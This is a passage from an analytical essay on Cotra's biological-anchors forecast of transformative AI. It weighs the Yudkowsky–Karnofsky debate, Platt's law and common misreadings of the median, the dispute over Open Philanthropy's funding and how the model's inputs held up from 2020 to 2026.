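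Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year assumes a fairly large team of good researchers with two to five years to improve on that year's methods and as much compute as they need. She thought such a team could have matched GPT's performance a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's several years early with significantly more, though she was not sure of the exact ratios. Her definition makes the claim more plausible but harder to check, because researchers in 2006 did not have unlimited compute.

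Christiano offered some evidence from chess. Modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. By this measure, hardware had contributed several times as much as software. But software looked far more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs basically could not scale that far. So the rate of algorithmic progress measured at an old level of performance may be a poor guide to the rate at a new level.

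Carl Shulman argued that compute might still be informative. Over the history of AI, he noted, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only at large scale. If new methods tend to appear soon after the hardware they need, a forecaster can learn something about the date without knowing the method. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI alignment, objected that a constant amount of research still produces new algorithms, so slow growth in the number of researchers does not make algorithms unimportant. Astral Codex Ten mostly sided with Shulman and so gave Cotra's report some weight.

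### The exchange over the upper bound

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character then falls back on a weaker claim, that even if the calculation can't identify the date, it should give a soft upper bound on the compute needed for human-level intelligence. The character asks how a calculation can set a bound on a quantity without telling us anything about it.

Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture would work at all, an assumption he calls "not only tentative but probably false". He imagined developers scaling the exact GPT architecture to what Cotra calculated as human size and training it with the methods of the time. He mostly suspected that its prediction error would level off not far beyond GPT-3's, and that it would perform about as well as he expected GPT-4 to, but not much better. Later models have passed that limit. He would also have told Moravec that, even if the biology was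 right, nobody knew that a given amount of compute would produce a given result. The first successful design might also include a major component that is not a neural network, in which case some of Cotra's parameters would not apply to it.

This objection is to the bound's premise that the big model path would work. Yudkowsky does not dispute that someone would take a working path once they could afford it, and he strongly agrees that developers would prefer a cheaper one. But if the big model path never works, A_big is infinite, and the inequality P(T ≤ y) ≥ P(A_big + L_big ≤ y) implies only that the probability of arrival by y is at least zero.

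The bound can hold even if the first successful design looks different, because a route that works sets a latest date whether or not anyone uses it. To reject the bound, Yudkowsky needs to argue that performance levels off or give another reason to think the route would fail.

Karnofsky did not defend the exact GPT architecture either. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that a slightly modified assumption, covering designs close to GPT's, seemed to him "tentative and probably true". That broader claim could hold even if Yudkowsky is right about the exact architecture. The bound depends only on the broader claim, since Cotra counts any design that succeeds with roughly the compute an anchor predicts.

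Neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky offered much evidence about that broader claim. Yudkowsky said he mostly suspected the levelling off, and Karnofsky accepted that there was room for disagreement. Allowing more kinds of design makes it more likely that at least one works, but weakens the case that calculations based on 2020 models correctly estimate the compute it would need.

### Why Yudkowsky still thinks the dates are too late

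Yudkowsky has his OpenPhil character object that it seems odd to call the calculation uninformative and also say that its dates are too late. The estimate is an upper bound if methods that need less compute will predictably beat the big model path, but if nobody knows whether that path works, the error could be in either direction. Yudkowsky admits that the objection has some force. He distinguishes his claim that the biological estimate "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at all" from his claim that his own model, which doesn't rely on that estimate, gives earlier dates.

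Yudkowsky's own model starts from the growth of knowledge. He recalls someone on the internet estimating, in about 2006, that evolution had used roughly 10⁴³ operations and concluding that AGI was far away. He thought the figure absurdly high at the time. He expected people to find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution, though he did not foresee that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a network's parameters to reduce its errors, would become the standard way to train AI. By the same reasoning, researchers with three decades to work should find a method that needs less computation than gradient descent on a brain-sized model.

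He was also confident that a mind as capable as a human's could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence each second, while a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. A fast serial machine can imitate many slow parallel ones, but the reverse is often impossible. He added that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation. One commenter disputed that figure, arguing that fast, reliable computation needs far more than the theoretical minimum. Another replied that a brain can use energy efficiently and still waste computation. None of this shows when anyone will discover the better software.

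For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested imagining a compute requirement that falls over time from the amount evolution used towards the amount needed to run one brain. He said gradient descent had already lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude, and more knowledge should lower it further. Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's framework already did this. The framework includes both anchors but keeps their weights fixed, so it never shifts probability from one kind of learning to another.

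New methods don't always reduce the compute requirement. The move from hand-written search programs to trained networks raised it enormously. Astral Codex Ten also noted that Yudkowsky's precedent was Moravec's forecast, which Yudkowsky considered too early, while he expected the biological anchors forecast to be too late. Karnofsky doubted that a new paradigm would be dominant by 2040, because deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade. He thought that earlier paradigms might have changed more often because they were making less progress.

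Astral Codex Ten later described Yudkowsky as arguing that either deep learning succeeds sooner than Cotra expected or researchers find a better paradigm before her date. Either way, AGI arrives before the 2050s. This leaves out a third possibility, that deep learning stalls and its replacement takes many decades, and Yudkowsky's earlier dates depend on that being unlikely.

He did not give a median, because he considered naming particular years harmful to his thinking, but he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. He therefore accepts the conclusion of the upper-bound argument, that TAI has at least an even chance of arriving by about 2052. He does not accept the calculation as support for it. The difference shows if we write the probability of arrival as

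P(T ≤ y) = w × F₁(y) + (1 − w) × G(y).

Here w is the probability that some anchor is high enough, F₁ is the affordability curve if one is, and G is the chance of arrival by year y if none is. The formula leaves out any lag and any cheaper route in the first case. Cotra's w is 90% in 2020, and she sets G to zero for this century. Dividing her 50% for 2052 by 0.9 gives an F₁ of about 56%. A reader closer to Yudkowsky might set w at 20% and G at 70% for 2052. The total would then be about 67%, with only 11 points coming from Cotra's calculation. If that reader lost confidence in G, they would have almost no support left for an early date, whereas Karnofsky would still have the big model path.

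A reader who holds this view need not move towards 2050 out of humility, because doubting one's own forecast is a reason to consider earlier dates as well as later ones. In Yudkowsky's essay, a character called Humbali argues that a less confident forecaster should have a flatter distribution, and so a later median. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. It is extremely flat, but it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years.

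### Platt's law

According to Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always place strong AI about 30 years ahead. Yudkowsky pointed out that the median in Cotra's report was about 30 years after publication, which fitted the law almost perfectly. He suspected that adjustable inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, had let her reach a date that sounded reasonable. He also admitted to bad forecasts of his own. He had once worn a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005", and in 1999 he had called 2020 the most realistic date for an AI that improves itself beyond human control.

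Famous forecasts fit the law only loosely. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years, though he cited Platt in the same speech and may have been joking. Astral Codex Ten counted 22 years for both Moravec, using the 2010 date, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by 2023.

The research group AI Impacts had collected a larger set of published forecasts. Matthew Barnett drew Platt's line through them and thought it held up well for a half-joking law. Karnofsky doubted that a fitted trend would lie close to the line. Barnett then ran a regression, described in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, and agreed that it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary,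 the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. The data therefore support "a few decades" better than exactly 30 years.

Karnofsky thought Moravec's 1988 answer of a few decades had been a good one. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060, and a forecast of 2010 to 2020 seemed impressively close to him for a technology nobody knew how to build. It was much closer than the common view that AI was nowhere near. If Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Karnofsky did, Moravec's forecast was closer still.

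A forecast can follow Platt's law and still be accurate once. Suppose that TAI arrives in 2030. Someone who always predicts it in 30 years is 12 years too early in 1988, right in 2000 and 20 years too late in 2020. A predicted date that moves forward with the calendar is uninformative about when TAI will arrive, but the early errors are no reason to expect the next error to be early too.

Forecasters can test Cotra's method by applying it with the information available in earlier years and checking whether it gives the same date. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character says the report includes this test and that the result was about 2050 each time. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, because someone looking back can choose the trends that happened to continue.

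Another test is to change the inputs. Astral Codex Ten reweighted the anchors, cut the spending cap from 1% to 0.1% of GDP, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved only to about 2065, partly because some changes made the date later and others made it earlier. Kokotajlo's inputs gave about 2030. The model can therefore produce answers other than 30 years, but forecasters have enough freedom in choosing inputs that their sense of what is reasonable can influence the result.

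The law matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than its prominence suggests. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher who defended the essay, said that removing the law would change none of the main arguments. Kokotajlo disagreed because he saw the law as evidence that bias had shaped Cotra's inputs. Such bias would explain how she reached 2050, but it wouldn't show whether compute can predict the date.

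### Whether the model restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different objection: in Astral Codex Ten's summary, Cotra's model is a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law continues. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards more computing power for the same money. If it continues for long enough, developers can afford almost any amount of computing power, however absurd the method that requires it.

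Some runs of the model support the objection. With Cotra's full hardware forecast, the chance of affordable compute by 2100 is 78%. It falls to 52% if hardware improves a little less than a thousandfold, and to 34% if prices never fall, which is too low for the forecast to have a median date this century. At 2020 prices, even the spending cap of about $2.2 trillion in 2100 would buy only about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the median requirement on the short-horizon anchor and far below the medium-horizon one.

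But a forecast can depend on an assumption about hardware without merely restating it. Two people who agree about hardware can get very different dates if they assume different compute requirements. The changes in probability are also roughly what the method should produce, because the requirements are spread over some 22 orders of magnitude, so each extra factor of ten in affordable compute adds several percentage points. Astral Codex Ten compared continued hardware progress to the background assumption that no meteor will strike the Earth. That comparison is too generous, because a slowdown in chips is much more likely than a meteor strike, and Cotra trusted her price forecast much less after 2040.

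In an aside, nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress and based that forecast mainly on one study of image classifiers. Cotra had said so herself. Astral Codex Ten later judged that nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses.

### Averaging over doubtful anchors

Cotra's use of six anchors may not protect the forecast from a mistake in one of them. Astral Codex Ten argued in 2026 that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the dates.

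A critic of that defence replied on the forum LessWrong that averaging can hide a faulty way of producing estimates. The critic began with Fermi estimation, which means guessing several quantities and multiplying them. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the typical error in the product is about

2^√5 ≈ 4.7,

because errors in different directions partly cancel. The method works well when people roughly understand each quantity. If one guess is wrong by ten orders of magnitude, the product will be too, however good the others are.

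Averaging several complete estimates has a similar limit. It reduces random error when the estimates all measure the same thing, such as how many deaths a malaria programme prevents. Cotra's anchors are competing hypotheses about what TAI requires, so averaging them is useful only if her method generates some hypotheses that are close to the truth.

The critic took the evolution anchor as a warning sign, because nematodes account for most of its computation and seem to have little to do with how humans became intelligent. Suppose an economist predicts 2.5% growth, but also sees a 10% chance that the Second Coming will end all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens will bring a huge boom. The two extremes might cancel out, but a finance minister would have good reason to distrust the 2.5% too.

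The analogy is unfair in one respect, because Cotra included the evolution anchor as a very high estimate. Counting irrelevant animals raises that estimate further, which does little to weaken it as an upper limit. The medium-horizon anchor also rests on different evidence, so an error about nematodes does not affect it.

These replies do not refute the critic's general point. All six anchors depend on the assumption that a biological quantity, suitably adjusted, indicates how much compute TAI needs. If that assumption is wrong, all six can be wrong together, and the spread between them does not measure how likely this is. Cotra's 10% reserve covers only the case where every anchor is too low. If they are all far too high, as Yudkowsky suspected, the reserve makes the forecast worse by moving the predicted date even later.

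To check the shared assumption, a forecaster needs cases where both the biological quantity and the AI's performance are known, and Cotra had a few. For example, she estimated that DeepMind's StarCraft system used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, and judged the two about equally impressive. Astral Codex Ten questioned what this comparison meant, because playing StarCraft and finding flowers are such different tasks.

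## How the median has been read and misread

Much of the public argument about Cotra's median concerns a simplified version of the claim she published. Critics, supporters and her own colleagues have all left out details that affect how a reader should use the number.

### Affordable compute reported as arrival

The most common short version of the forecast leaves out affordability. In his popular 2021 summary, Karnofsky reproduced the report's main chart and told readers they could "roughly read the y-axis as the probability that transformative AI is developed" by each year, though he added that the report had more nuance. He gave its conclusions as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

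The chart is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive only if the reader also accepts Cotra's judgement that the delays and shortcuts she left out roughly cancel. She used the numbers that way in 2020, so the caption matches her own practice, but it presents her judgement as a result of the calculation.

The distinction affects which news should change the forecast. Cheaper chips shift the affordability curve, while a licensing rule that delays a finished design by three years changes only the arrival date. Someone who thinks the chart already forecasts arrival may assume that Cotra allowed for such delays and not add them.

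### One year in place of a distribution

People also quote the median as if it were the predicted year. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky had twice that year attacked the 2050 median without mentioning its very wide error bars. The commenter wrote that Cotra's curve gave roughly a 25% chance by 2040, while Yudkowsky's own remarks seemed to imply about 50%. That is a small disagreement for this subject, since the technology's arrival by 2040 would favour his forecast over hers by only two to one. The commenter later withdrew the complaint, saying they were just cross and did not want a reply.

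The middle 80% of the forecast starts in 2031 and extends past 2100. A foundation that believed TAI would arrive in 2052 could sensibly invest its money in 2020 and spend it decades later. But a foundation that sees a one-in-ten chance of TAI by 2031 has a reason to spend some of the money right away.

Summaries of the forecast can also omit its late end. Karnofsky wrote in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen that the analysis could be run in many ways but "they all point to transformative AI this century". Barnett objected to the sentence on Twitter in March 2022. Karnofsky answered in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that he stood by nearly everything in the email and had deliberately simplified it. Yet his own popular summary gave only about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100 under the evolution anchor. A reader who takes the email literally would see no value in work that is useful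 only if transformative AI does not arrive this century, such as training people for long careers in ordinary science.

### A soft bound turned into a deadline

Early in 2023, soon after Davidson's model of automation came out, someone writing a draft partly for beginners explained why it cited biological anchors. The writer thought the report was meant to give "a big upper bound" and that it showed "we have quite likely at most until 2048".

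The soft bound applies to the median. The model's probability for 2048 is about 42%, so a reader who accepts every premise of the upper-bound argument and assumes no lag can conclude only that TAI has at least a 42% chance of arriving by then. "Quite likely" suggests a higher probability. On the same curve, 75% confidence would require a deadline in the 2090s.

A person who plans around 2048 as the last possible date will keep nothing in reserve for later years. They may also decide in 2049 that the method has failed, although under the model the compute was more likely than not to still be unaffordable in 2048.

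A more modest use of the bound, suggested by a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, is to persuade people who treat biological quantities as a minimum. They may assume that AI can't succeed until computers match some enormous natural total, and so not expect it until after 2100. The report gives them a reason to consider earlier dates, even if it doesn't set a date by which AI must arrive.

### Transformative AI and human-level AI

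Astral Codex Ten wrote in February 2022 that Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra for a report on "when human-level AI would arrive". In December 2025, Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described her result as a median for AGI. Cotra's own term was transformative AI, which she defined by its effect on economic growth.

Barnett pointed this out in a reply to Yudkowsky. He quoted Cotra's calculation that the world economy would more than double within four years of TAI's development, and her description of this as a very extreme standard. He thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for that event, and his own was around 2045. He did not think anything had falsified the report's dates.

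Either human-level AI or TAI could arrive first. An AI might match people at most intellectual work but fail to raise growth tenfold because it cost too much to run or because factories and robots had yet to be built. Or a group of narrower systems might automate enough research to start accelerating growth before any of them could match people at everything. Barnett's reply doesn't settle how far apart the dates are, because Cotra also thought that a cheap virtual remote worker would be enough for TAI. Readers can treat the two dates as close only if they agree with her that remote workers alone could produce growth of 20 to 30% a year.

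In his summary, Karnofsky also defined TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", and he concentrated on what he called PASTA, AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Neither description includes tenfold growth. A labour ministry preparing for job losses needs to know when capable systems will be affordable, while a treasury forecasting tax revenue needs to know when growth will take off. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament judged artificial general intelligence by 2070 more than three times as likely as TAI, so using one date for the other can be a large mistake.

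### One author's draft and an institution's view

When Cotra announced the report in September 2020, she asked people not to post the key graphs or otherwise share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way." She explained that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and that it might well contain errors. She had written most of it before July and had not fully incorporated the comments she had received since.

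A year later, Karnofsky called the work "an Open Philanthropy analysis" in a footnote to his summary. He included the footnote to disclose that he was the foundation's co-chief executive, but it also attached the foundation's name to the forecast. Astral Codex Ten introduced the report by noting that Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and that its decisions were important. In a 2025 post, Yudkowsky treated the report as a prime example of how the foundation reasoned.

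The report was one researcher's draft, and Open Philanthropy had not adopted its dates when she posted it. It still had influence there. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the method the biggest input to his thinking on timelines, apart from his trust in other people's views. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had designed its process to put "major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers", so a report can guide one leader's decisions without becoming policy, and another grantmaker may hold quite different views. Finding out what the foundation acted on requires looking at the grants and asking the people who made them.

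### A late median used against early dates

In the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant expected prominent forecasts of AGI by 2027 to prove much too early. They wrote that, if they did, Cotra would deserve credit for countering them with her predictions. This uses her median as evidence against earlier dates. Karnofsky had written in December 2021 that the report gives no argument against earlier dates to someone who expects TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors.

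A month earlier, Karnofsky had been less clear about this. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of TAI by 2036 above 50%, partly because of the report's figures for long-horizon training. His other reasons, such as the lack of any particular sign that a new paradigm was coming, were his own judgements.

The two statements are compatible if the calculation counts only against arguments that rely on the training method whose cost it estimates. Cotra's figures are a strong objection to someone who expects TAI in 2030 from a brain-sized model trained on month-long tasks, because nobody could pay for that training run. They have little force against someone who expects short tasks or a new kind of algorithm to be enough.

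A common way of combining forecasts goes wrong here. Take a reader who puts the chance of TAI by 2036 at 60%, entirely because of routes outside Cotra's model. Averaging this with the model's 20% gives 40%. But the model describes an additional way for TAI to arrive. If the routes are independent and there is no lag, the combined chance is

1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 68%.

Cotra's figure should therefore raise this reader's estimate slightly. It would lower the estimate only if the reader had expected the big model path to produce transformative AI sooner than her cost estimates allow.

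### How the short versions spread

Cotra had asked for context, but her report also encouraged the first misreading. Karnofsky noted in his November 2021 essay that the report estimates when there will be enough compute and then calls this an estimate of when TAI will be developed. Her advice to read the probabilities as a rough central estimate also encouraged this misreading.

Karnofsky played a larger part because he wrote for people who would never open the report. His summary presented the research as an effort to forecast "one number", the year by which TAI will be developed. It surrounded the chart with several thousand words of explanation, including a long list of ways the forecast might be too early or too late, so it was hardly the low-bandwidth sharing that Cotra had asked people to avoid. But the caption made it easy for readers to overlook the distinction between being able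 to afford TAI and having it. He then published the essay on bounding, which corrected the impression that the method identifies the most likely year. He said he was not proposing a new interpretation and that he thought Cotra mostly agreed with him.

Karnofsky in turn complained that Yudkowsky's essay made it easy to get the wrong idea of the report and of Open Philanthropy's view of it. One of the essay's defenders thought its real target was the narrower belief that the report gives strong grounds for expecting AGI around 2050 rather than 2030 or 2070. Since the report was full of hedges and Karnofsky used it only for bounds, the defender wasn't sure the two sides disagreed about this.

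Yudkowsky argued in the 2021 essay that hedges would not help, because a huge, careful report with many alternative calculations would probably gain authority from them, whatever caveats it included about its uncertainty. In a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, a former market analyst described a way to avoid the problem. In 2015 the analyst had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the analyst persuaded the firm to publish a flowchart of possible developments and responses instead of a number.

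Cotra could have done something similar, but without her numbers, Kokotajlo could not have changed the inputs and found a median of about 2030. Open Philanthropy also wanted to know whether the probability of TAI within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent, which a flowchart can't show. The better remedy was to publish the whole curve and label it as affordability wherever it appeared. Cotra and Karnofsky could both have done this, and it would have prevented at least the first two misreadings.

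### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's funding

In a post on 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement of having held badly mistaken beliefs about when AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, a more serious charge than misreading. He said that these beliefs controlled funding and that their holders promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's 30-year median and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

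He thought so partly because he recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the two reports represented the outlook that would decide whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, received money. He acknowledged that he had been an outsider and asked people with better information to correct him.

He would change his mind about timelines if, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected AI within 30 years had controlled substantial funding or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He did not count tolerance of internal dissent, or public statements that conceded a 10% chance by 2036. He compared such statements to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it takes on enough water to sink within the next week. Under the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Contradict my take on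 OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he explained that he chose the cutoff because people no longer lost status by expecting AI soon after ChatGPT came out, so their opinions from then on were weak evidence of how they had reasoned before.

#### Medians and grants

Some people accept part of the charge but reject the rest. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of the foundation's view around 2020, if one had to attribute a view to it. Karnofsky's own median, near 2060, was later than Cotra's, which fits Yudkowsky's memory that dissent among the leaders tended towards longer timelines.

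But Shah thought these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research. People who expect AI in 30 years still usually prefer to prepare for an earlier arrival, because they have more influence over that outcome. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety group Redwood Research, argued that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let p be the chance of TAI by 2036, and suppose a grant does m times as much good if TAI arrives by then as it does otherwise. The share of the grant's expected value that comes from the early scenarios is

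pm / (pm + 1 − p).

With Cotra's 2020 figure of 15% and an m of 5, the share is 47%, so a foundation with a median of 2050 could reasonably choose many of its grants with the next 16 years in mind. With her 2022 figure of 35%, the share rises to 73%, so the forecast still affects how far a funder leans towards urgent work.

Shlegeris's main documentary evidence was a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that a probability above 10% for advanced AI within 20 years was important to giving the cause such high priority. Shlegeris thought the foundation's safety work would have looked completely different if it had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than 30 years away. He admitted that he had backed up only some of his claims with evidence.

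Karnofsky also revisited his earlier dates in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving and he had moved to Anthropic. He now gave TAI a better than even chance by about 2031, and accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad ones, depending on how foreseeable the change had been. But he said that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk, he had spent a lot of time asking what it should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

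Karnofsky also denied that better forecasts would necessarily have led to better grants. A trader can make a good decision about whether to buy a share, and hedge the risks, without working out a full probability distribution for its price. Many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for alignment research, less work on policy and faster spending in general. Karnofsky thought that following their advice would often have produced worse results.

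#### Shorter dates inside and outside the foundation

Shlegeris said that many staff members had medians under 30 years. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast, and that some close advisers had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another participant recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but did not want this known. They feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. If that recollection is right, outsiders had less chance to see the shorter forecasts than the longer ones.

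The best-documented dates come from a 2017 exercise run by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. The participants were well-known staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks. Each person drew a curve showing their probability of AGI over time, without seeing the other curves. Ord reported eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, and removing any one participant doesn't change it. Ord's own median was also 2034.

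These figures are good evidence against the claim that Oxford's effective altruists shared a 30-year median. Yudkowsky had used MacAskill as an example of the Oxford group, but he agreed that Ord also counted. MacAskill said he had been wrong about timelines in 2017 and should not be taken as representative of the others. The exercise is weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, because the eight staff members of an Oxford institute did not decide Open Philanthropy's grants. The exercise also remained private and concerned AGI rather than TAI.

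Publicly promoted forecasts are harder to find. A commenter cited a 2017 paper, produced by the Finnish foreign ministry with the Future of Humanity Institute, that mentions a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. But the figure came from a survey of AI experts, and the paper warned about the survey's small sample and selection bias. Davidson's model is a stronger candidate. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT's release, too late for Yudkowsky's cutoff. But someone who had worked on its code said the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared. Shah added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, revived a suppressed report and polished it in two months.

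#### What remains unresolved

Nobody in the discussion produced a breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants by assumed timeline, or a list of staff medians from before ChatGPT. The evidence that short timelines guided its grantmaking is therefore limited to the 2016 essay and the memories of people who were mostly defending decisions they had made or benefited from. Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is a conversation that nobody else confirmed.

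His claim about indirect influence is also unresolved. He thought that researchers knew what their funder believed and adjusted their work to suit, through selection or self-interest, but he had no estimate of how much each contributed. Shah remembered Open Philanthropy trying to prevent this. While he worked at the funded centre, he asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, and was frustrated when they refused to give it in case grantees adapted to it. He still thought that some communities had deferred to the foundation a great deal, mostly because of its reputation for good thinking.

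Yudkowsky suspected similar pressure on the superforecasters whose work the foundation used, saying they had given AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter checked the results of the 2022 tournament and found that the superforecasters had given at least 5%. They had also predicted much smaller training budgets than Cotra had, which would be surprising if they were trying to please her employer. Yudkowsky replied that the foundation might have signalled that it wanted people to disagree by arguing for later dates. He cited its contest for critiques of its views on AI, saying that all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. He conceded that the superforecasters might simply have been worse at forecasting AI than Open Philanthropy.

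The participants also disagreed about whether a median of 2050 was a bad belief to hold in 2020. One of them compared it with Yudkowsky's own expectations. In 2017 Yudkowsky had bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he had tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, but the commenter took them to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. Cotra's forecast translated to a median of about 2056 for AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would prove closer if such an AI appeared before 2037 and Cotra if it appeared later, and gave the earlier outcome a 55% chance. Yudkowsky replied that his real position had been that nobody knew the date, and that he had called Cotra's date too late only because people insisted he say in which direction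 she was wrong.

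## Where the readings part, and what 2020 to 2026 shows

Whether a median near 2050 was a bad forecast depends on what it was forecasting. If a company built TAI in 2029, a forecast of 2052 would look poor as a best guess of the arrival date but would still be correct as a rough latest date. It would remain unclear when the big model path becomes affordable, because the company might have taken another route.

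### A test for each reading

| Reading of 2052 | What follows if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability date | An even chance that some project can pay for the training run by 2052 | Chip prices, budgets or algorithms that depart from the assumed trends |
| Soft upper bound | At least an even chance of TAI by 2052 | No TAI long after developers could afford the compute |
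| Central estimate | An even chance of TAI by 2052, but only about 8% by 2030 | TAI much earlier or much later |
| No information | Affordable compute is a poor guide to the arrival date | TAI at roughly the compute that an anchor predicted |

Anyone can check Cotra's trends without waiting for TAI. If the trends are wrong, the affordability date is wrong too, even if a worldwide ban prevents anyone from building TAI. Required compute is harder to check, because a successful run would show only that its own compute was enough, and a smaller run might also have worked.

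A single outcome can favour one probability distribution over another, though it can't refute either. Cotra's curve gives 8% by 2030 and Kokotajlo's inputs give about 50%, so the arrival of transformative AI by 2030 would be about six times as probable on his version. If it did arrive by then, a reader who had trusted Cotra's version twice as much as Kokotajlo's should trust his about three times as much as hers.

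Early arrival is consistent with the upper bound, and late arrival is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Interpolating Cotra's curve gives about 63% for 2070, so the bound allows up to a 37% chance of no TAI by then. Late arrival would be much stronger evidence if several developers had completed runs as large as the anchors require and none had produced TAI. If a ban had prevented those runs, nobody would have learned whether the big model path works.

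The view that the calculation is uninformative is the hardest to test by when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 for reasons other than the calculation, so an early arrival would support his forecast but would not show that compute was a poor guide to the date.

### What happened to the inputs

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten reviewed Cotra's inputs using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model, which Davidson extended.

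Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but they did not allow for longer training runs. Their main error was in expecting algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure was 3.0. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold they had assumed. Over six years, that is a 1.5-million-fold increase instead of about 2,200-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the two rates on a logarithmic scale.

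The size of the error depends on the period. In the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute grows only about 2.5-fold a year after 2025, because Cotra expected spending to rise more slowly by then.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on the study of image classifiers. Later research found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simplest improvements, and hard ones. The study measured progress on an easy task, matching a 2012 system, whereas advancing the frontier is hard. Cotra made the error worse by assuming a slower rate than the study's, but even the study's rate gives only a 1.7-fold gain each year.

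According to Astral Codex Ten, Crox re-ran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got AGI in 2030. Faster growth alone moves the model's date for full economic automation only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach late 2028, the compute requirement must also fall from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², which depends on a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research. The aggressive, central and conservative scenarios then average about 2030. Because the new requirement comes from what existing AI can do, the agreement with current forecasts does not validate the biological part of the method.

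Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress also affects the forecast. If algorithms in the worked example improve threefold a year and nothing else changes, the crossing stays in 2045. Progress reaches the thousandfold limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but the remaining compute is still not affordable until 2045. Without the limit, the faster rate moves the crossing to about 2033, when algorithms are about a million times as efficient as in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's. In this simplified calculation, that is true only if the correction removes the limit as well as raising the rate.

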